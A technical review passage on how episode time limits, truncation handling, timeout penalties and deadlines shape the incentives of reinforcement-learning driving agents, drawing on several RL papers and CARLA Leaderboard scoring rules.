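In code, a single flag can mark the difference between an episode that truly ends and one that a time limit cuts off (a truncation). In the standard formula that Honda and colleagues give, a collision sets this flag to 1. Setting it to 1 when time runs out treats the time limit like a crash with no penalty. After a truncation, *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for these calculations, must be given a separate estimate of future reward, because the next entry in the learner's memory belongs to a new episode.

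In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue that the right way to handle a time limit depends on the task. If the agent has only a fixed time to perform, the limit is part of the task, and reaching it should count as termination. If the designer uses the limit only to restart the agent in varied situations, the learner should keep bootstrapping when time runs out. Using the second approach, they trained a one-legged hopping figure in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

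*Learning to Locomote*, by Reda, Tao and van de Panne, calls the same technique the "infinite bootstrap" trick and tests it with a different learning algorithm and a limit of 1,000 steps. The technique improved performance significantly, most of all for two figures that often reached the limit. The paper adds that researchers often overlook the technique or don't document it, so even when a paper reports a time limit, readers may not be able to tell how its learner handled expiry.

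*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* applies it to driving, with episodes of 20, 30 or 40 seconds. Driving has no natural end after 40 seconds, so bootstrapping estimates future reward more accurately than treating the time limit as the end of the task. But with bootstrapping, a designer cannot rely on short episodes to limit the effect of a survival bonus.

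Running episodes past their nominal end has a similar effect. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this to reduce the bias from ignoring later rewards, and gives a formula for the number of extra steps. If rewards never exceed 1 point per step and the discount factor is 0.99, 459 extra steps keep the error below 1 point. A parked car earning 1 point per step would then have an estimated value of at least 99 throughout the nominal episode, close to the 100 it would have with no time limit.

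### When the agent cannot see the clock

A designer could deliberately treat the time limit as a termination to make idling less attractive. This works badly if the agent's input doesn't include the time remaining. A parked car with 100 steps left then looks the same to the agent as one with 1 step left, although their values are 63.4 and 1.

The learner receives contradictory lessons about this one state. In 99 of 100 steps, the lesson is "1 point plus 0.99 times the value of being parked". In the last, it is "1 point and nothing more". Averaging them gives

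v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99v,

so the estimate v settles at about 50, too low for most of the first half of the episode and far too high near the end.

Pardo and colleagues point out that the average also changes with the agent's behaviour. If an agent stays in one place for a whole episode of T steps, 1 in T of its steps there ends the episode. If it always leaves before time runs out, none of them do. A parking place can therefore gain value just because the car has started to leave it earlier. Learning from stored experience makes this worse, because old recordings reflect how often time ran out under an earlier policy.

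Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks. Adding the remaining time significantly improved performance and stability. Standard PPO often did as well at first but then levelled off, because a better agent reaches the time limit more often and so receives more conflicting training signals. Without discounting, standard PPO often failed badly. On the hopping task, an undiscounted agent without the time input learned to stay in place and collect its survival bonus.

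That result links a badly handled time limit directly to idling, but it comes from a single figure, and the paper does not isolate the bonus as the cause. Pardo and colleagues note that an agent that cannot observe the time may still do well if it rarely reaches the limit, discounts heavily, or observes something else that indicates the time, such as distance travelled. Distance stops indicating the time once a car parks on an empty road, because the car then observes the same thing at every step.

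### A penalty for running out of time

A designer can also deduct points when the clock runs out. Suppose arriving at step N earns a goal reward of G, and waiting until step T incurs a penalty of P. Without discounting, the earlier dawdling inequality becomes

bN + G > bT − P,

so arriving beats waiting if P is greater than b(T − N) − G. With a bonus of 1 point per step, a 200-step journey, a 1,000-step limit and 50 points for arriving, P must exceed 750.

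Discounting drastically changes the penalty needed to offset the advantage of waiting. At a discount factor of 0.99, driving straight to the goal is worth 93.4 points, and waiting until the limit is worth 100.0 before the penalty. A penalty 1,000 steps away is discounted to about 0.00004 of its size, so closing the 6.6-point gap would take a penalty of roughly 152,000.

These calculations assume that the agent observes the time. To an agent that doesn't, the penalty appears random and could come at any step. If the learner also treats expiry as a truncation, a car that stays parked for all 1,000 steps incurs an average penalty of P/1,000 per step, which lowers the estimated value of parking by P/10. A penalty of about 66 points would then be enough to discourage parking, though the same penalty can be negligible for an agent that observes the time.

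A timeout penalty large enough to make a car reach the goal doesn't make it hurry if it can observe the time remaining, because it can still wait and arrive on the last permitted step. The same is true of a large goal reward.

Designers must also weigh the timeout penalty against the penalties for other endings, such as collisions. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) deducts 10 points and ends the episode if the car takes too long to make progress. The penalty for a collision is 1 point plus the car's speed in metres per second, so a crash below 9 m/s loses fewer points than running out of time. A car stuck in a queue with its time almost gone would lose 10 points by correctly waiting, but only 2 by hitting the vehicle ahead at 1 m/s.

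### Budgets based on route length

A fixed limit is generous on short routes and strict on long ones. Zhang, Xu and Yu (2022), in *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate the limit for their CARLA car from the length of each route:

steps allowed = route length/(minimum speed × step duration).

The time limit is based on a minimum speed of 5 m/s and a step duration of 0.05 seconds, so a 500-metre route gets 500/(5 × 0.05) = 2,000 steps, or 100 seconds. Unlike a speed floor, this limit allows the car to drive below 5 m/s for part of the route as long as it averages at least 5 m/s overall.

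Longer routes also allow more time for stops, even though a stop can last just as long on a short route. A car driving at 10 m/s has 50 seconds to spare on a 500-metre route but only 10 on a 100-metre one, where a single 30-second red light would put it over the time limit.

Zhang, Xu and Yu treat expiry as a truncation and attach no penalty. Their reward function gives points for distance along the route and 100 points for stopping at the destination, so a car that stays parked earns nothing before the cutoff and has no later reward to include in its estimated return. The step budget saves training time, and the incentive to drive comes from the rewards for distance and arrival. With a survival bonus, a parked car on a 500-metre route would collect the bonus for all 2,000 steps, and its estimated return would include further bonuses after the cutoff.

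### Deadlines for setting off

A separate deadline for starting to move can penalize an idle car well before the overall time limit. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained a car to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two vehicles that braked periodically. The car had to cover at least 3 metres in the first 500 steps and finish within 7,500. The penalty for missing either deadline was 50 points, the same as for a collision, and the reward for arriving was 100.

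The early deadline influences a car at the start far more than the late one does. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, a 50-point penalty is worth about 30 points when it is 500 steps away and 0.03 points when it is 7,500 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty would be worth only about 0.3 points even at 500 steps.

But once a car has covered its 3 metres, it can stop again. In one experiment, the researchers hid some of the surrounding vehicles from the car at random, with no signal that they were hidden. The trained car finished about 70% of its test drives when it could see everything. When at least one vehicle ahead was invisible, it either crashed or waited until the 7,500 steps ran out. In the drives where it waited, it must have met the start deadline, since missing it would have ended the episode at step 500.

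A survival bonus can't explain the waiting, because the car received points only for progress towards the goal, at 3 to 5 per metre. A car that stopped halfway missed at least 225 points for progress as well as the 100 for arriving. The risk of a crash is a better explanation. The penalties for crashing and for delay were equal, but if the policy predicts a crash as soon as the car moves, discounting makes the delay penalty count for less because it comes thousands of steps later.

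*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* ends an episode after 600 seconds, or earlier if the car moves away from its goal and then goes more than 500 steps without getting closer than it had been before. The second rule catches a car that sets off and then wanders, which a deadline for setting off would miss.

### CARLA's rule for blocked vehicles

CARLA's public benchmark stops a route when a car has taken no action for 180 simulated seconds, according to CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*. Roach and the agents trained by Jaeger and colleagues had half that time, 90 seconds, in training. The benchmark also limits the total time for each route.

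Being blocked carries no penalty of its own. The car keeps its score for the part of the route it has completed and loses the chance to complete the rest. The benchmark penalizes driving much more slowly than nearby traffic, but it applies this penalty only each time the car completes a quarter of the route, so a stationary car doesn't incur it.

According to the CARLA Leaderboard's notice about its March 2025 scoring change, entrants had learned to raise their scores by deliberately ending the simulation after part of the route. Under the old scoring, each infraction multiplied the score by a factor below 1, so driving further could lower the score more than the extra distance raised it. The new scoring divides the completed share of the route by 1 plus the sum of the infraction coefficients.

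The next table shows the effect for a car that hits another vehicle once in every tenth of the route. For each collision, the old scoring uses an illustrative factor of 0.7, and the new scoring uses the current coefficient, which is also 0.7.

| Route completed before stopping | Old scoring | New scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 100% | 2.8 | 12.5 |

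This car does best by stopping after 30% of the route under the old scoring, but by finishing the route under the new one. The organisers' claim that early stopping will no longer work holds only if infractions are spread fairly evenly. A car that has completed 80% of a route without an infraction scores 80 if it stops. If it drives on and hits one vehicle, it scores 100/1.7, or about 59. Stopping is therefore better if the chance of that collision is above 49%.

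The entrants were people choosing when to stop, and no training reward was involved. They still had the same incentive as the parked car, because waiting out the clock carried no penalty and moving was risky.

### Rushing and congestion

A deadline can also make a car drive dangerously. Pardo and colleagues built a small example called Queue of Cars, in which a car is stuck behind slow traffic nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a crash. The car earns a reward only for reaching the exit.

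Consider a car one place from the exit, and suppose it stays where it is in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts. With unlimited time it should wait, since it will eventually reach the exit without risk. With two steps left it should still wait, because waiting now and overtaking on the last step if it still hasn't exited gives it a 90% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 88% if it overtakes at once. On the last step it should overtake, because that gives it an 80% chance, compared with 50% if it waits.

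PPO agents that could see the clock learned to time their risks this way. Those that couldn't see it settled on a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking, which varied with the random seed. Seeing the clock therefore helps an agent earn more reward, but it also lets the agent take risks when the reward makes them worthwhile.

The size of the expiry penalty determines how far such a gamble can go. Suppose that on its last step a car will certainly run out of time if it waits, while a risky move would bring it to the goal with probability a and cause a crash with probability c. If C is the crash penalty, the move is worthwhile when

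a(G + P) > c(C − P).

If the penalties for running out of time and crashing are equal, any chance of arriving justifies any risk of crashing for a car that would otherwise run out of time. Grabowsky and colleagues set both penalties at 50 points and the goal reward at 100, which would give a car this incentive if it could observe the time. Their car probably could not exploit it, because the inputs they list do not include the time. If running out of time carried no penalty, risking a crash would be worthwhile only when a crash was less than twice as likely as arrival.

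A survival bonus adds to the problem when the time limit counts as a termination, because the penalty it implies for crashing shrinks as time runs out. With a bonus of 1 point per step, that penalty is 9 points with 10 steps left and zero on the last step.

Congestion creates a different problem because a time limit applies equally to a car that could move but doesn't and a car that is blocked. In some situations in CARLA's benchmark, other road users can block the car indefinitely. After four minutes, the simulator releases the car but records an infraction with a coefficient of 0.4, which would reduce an otherwise perfect score to 100/1.4, or about 71. The four-minute wait is longer than the 180 seconds allowed for a blocked vehicle, and the published criteria don't explain how the two limits interact.

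During training, truncation without a penalty is the gentlest way to handle a car delayed in a queue. Designers who want a penalty could pause the time limit while the car is queuing, but they would then have to distinguish real queues from parked vehicles, as with the exemptions for low-speed endings.

### Experiments that changed the limit

No driving study seems to have varied only the time limit. The closest evidence comes from *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studied simpler tasks where an agent has to reach a target as quickly as possible. In one task, the agent must get a ball into a cup. The researchers let an untrained policy act at random for 20,000 steps under different time limits and counted how often it succeeded.

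The time limit made a substantial difference. A longer limit gives the agent more time to reach the target, but it can also keep the agent stuck for longer where it learns nothing. In experiments on four tasks with several time limits, agents that reached the target more often at the start of training also performed better at the end.

A designer could run the same quick check on a driving task before training, but it might miss idling. A car that steers at random usually crashes long before its time runs out, so the time limit would have little effect on the count. The limit starts to affect the count once the car has learned to brake, so a useful experiment would have to repeat the count during training while keeping the reward and the handling of expiry fixed.
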